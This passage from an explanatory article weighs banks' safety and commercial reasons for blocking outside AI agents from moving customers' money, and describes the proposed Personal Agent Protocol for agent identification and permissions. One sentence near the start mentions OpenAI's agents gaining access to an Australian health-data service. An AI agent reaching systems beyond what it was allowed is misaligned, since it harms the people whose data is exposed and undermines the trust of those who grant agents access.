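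Some of the other evidence is less relevant because it doesn't show how often a customer's own assistant would pay the wrong person. Hong links the banks' concerns to incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian health-data service. He also mentions a campaign in which criminals allegedly used agents to steal more than 600,000 card records.

The commercial explanation is that agents could deprive banks of cheap deposits. A customer who leaves $20,000 in an account that pays no interest, when another bank would pay 3%, gives up $600 a year. Most people don't bother to move the money. An agent could compare rates every night and move it for them, and a bank that relies on cheap deposits would then have to pay higher rates or lose the deposits.

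The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, because none of the four firms has said it is protecting its deposits. But Wurster told Reuters that Schwab blocks agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience", and controlling the experience is mostly a commercial concern. JPMorgan blocks outside agents from moving money but is building Smart Cash, so it evidently doesn't object to software that moves customers' cash. In 2025 it also negotiated fees with Plaid and other data companies for access to its customers' data.

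Read-only access fits both explanations. It prevents an outside agent from sending money to the wrong place, and it means customers have to move their deposits themselves. A bank could easily have both motives, and for now they lead to the same policy.

If agents became easier to control, a bank that cared mainly about safety should be willing to admit one that identifies itself, has a low spending limit and comes from a developer that accepts liability for its mistakes. Bank of America may be moving that way, since it is writing liability rules with agent developers. If a bank kept such an agent out while its own tool made the same transfers, it would be hard to believe that safety was its main reason.

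### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, the customer service company behind τ-bench, are developing a standard that could help with part of this. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", covers how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and works with the company on a task, such as buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage.

Today, a bank that receives a correct password may have to guess whether a person or a program typed it. Under a standard like Poppy, the agent would identify itself, so the bank could treat it differently from the customer. For example, the bank might let the agent pay the electricity company but not add a new payee, or ask the customer to confirm anything above $200. The bank would also have a record that an agent was involved, which would help if the customer later disputed the payment.

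Sierra says the protocol complements other standards. It covers who the agent is and what it is allowed to do, while signed mandates like Google's set limits on a particular purchase. The bank can't use either to confirm that the agent has chosen the right landlord from two with similar names.

The protocol would also be voluntary. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so developers have little reason to adopt the protocol unless banks give identified agents more access than they do now. Meta has an interest in getting Muse past the banks' restrictions, and it declined to tell Fortune whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks blocked agents.
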